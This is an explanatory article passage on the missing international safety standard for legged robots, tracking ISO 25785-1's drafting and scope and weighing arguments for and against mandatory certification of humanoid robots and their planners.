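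Legged robots have no finished international safety standard of their own. According to BSI's notice proposing one, the standard for driverless industrial trucks excludes machines that balance, ISO 10218 doesn't deal with the risks of moving around, and the standard for personal-care robots doesn't cover industrial sites.

ISO 25785-1 is meant to fill that gap. It was a working draft in June 2025, according to *ISO/WD 25785-1*, a page from Serbia's standards institute (ISS). In March 2026, DIN, the German standards body, began a project to adopt it as a German and European standard. By June 2026, ISO listed it as a committee draft under consultation, so national standards bodies still have to vote on it before publication.

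Once finished, the standard will cover only workplaces that bar or restrict public access. It will not cover a walking robot on a hospital ward, a humanoid in a home, or a humanoid that a remote driver steers entirely. It also covers only the robot itself, and a second part will cover how integrators fit such robots into a workplace. A separate ISO draft covers other industrial mobile robots but excludes those that must balance to stay upright.

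### Should certification be compulsory?

Perlo and colleagues argue for mandatory testing and certification, along with clearer rules on who is liable. The people at risk can't protect themselves by choosing a safer product, because a hospital can't check how a robot's planner was trained and a visitor doesn't choose the robot. Manufacturers are also racing to sell humanoids, and a company that spends an extra year on testing may lose customers to one that doesn't, unless a binding requirement imposes the same delay on both.

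The case against early rules is also strong, because a rule can be right for one machine and dangerous for another. For example, a law requiring every emergency stop to cut power immediately would suit most fixed arms but not a humanoid that needs power to stay upright.

Certificates also apply only to the version the assessor tested. If approval takes six months and the software changes every month, the company has to delay its safety fixes or sell an uncertified version. Perlo and colleagues accept part of this argument. They say that continuous learning challenges existing safety testing methods, and that the overlap between the EU's AI Act and its machinery rules had already created "confusing and tangled requirements" by 2025. They want industry-led standards to provide some clarity while legislation catches up.

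These objections apply mostly to rules that prescribe a design. They are much weaker against requirements to test every stop and fallback, keep logs, report near-misses and admit outside investigators, because these make sense whether a robot has wheels or legs. Governments could impose such requirements now. Compliance would cost small companies proportionally more, but a company that can't afford to record its near-misses probably shouldn't deploy robots around patients.

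Certifying the planner is harder. Under the EU's rules, an independent body may check a robot's safety functions while nobody outside the company tests whether the robot would bring water to a fasting patient. Testing that would require a trustworthy pass mark, which existing benchmarks don't provide. Even *EmbodiSafety* passes plans that leave out up to half of necessary precautions, which is far too lenient for certification.
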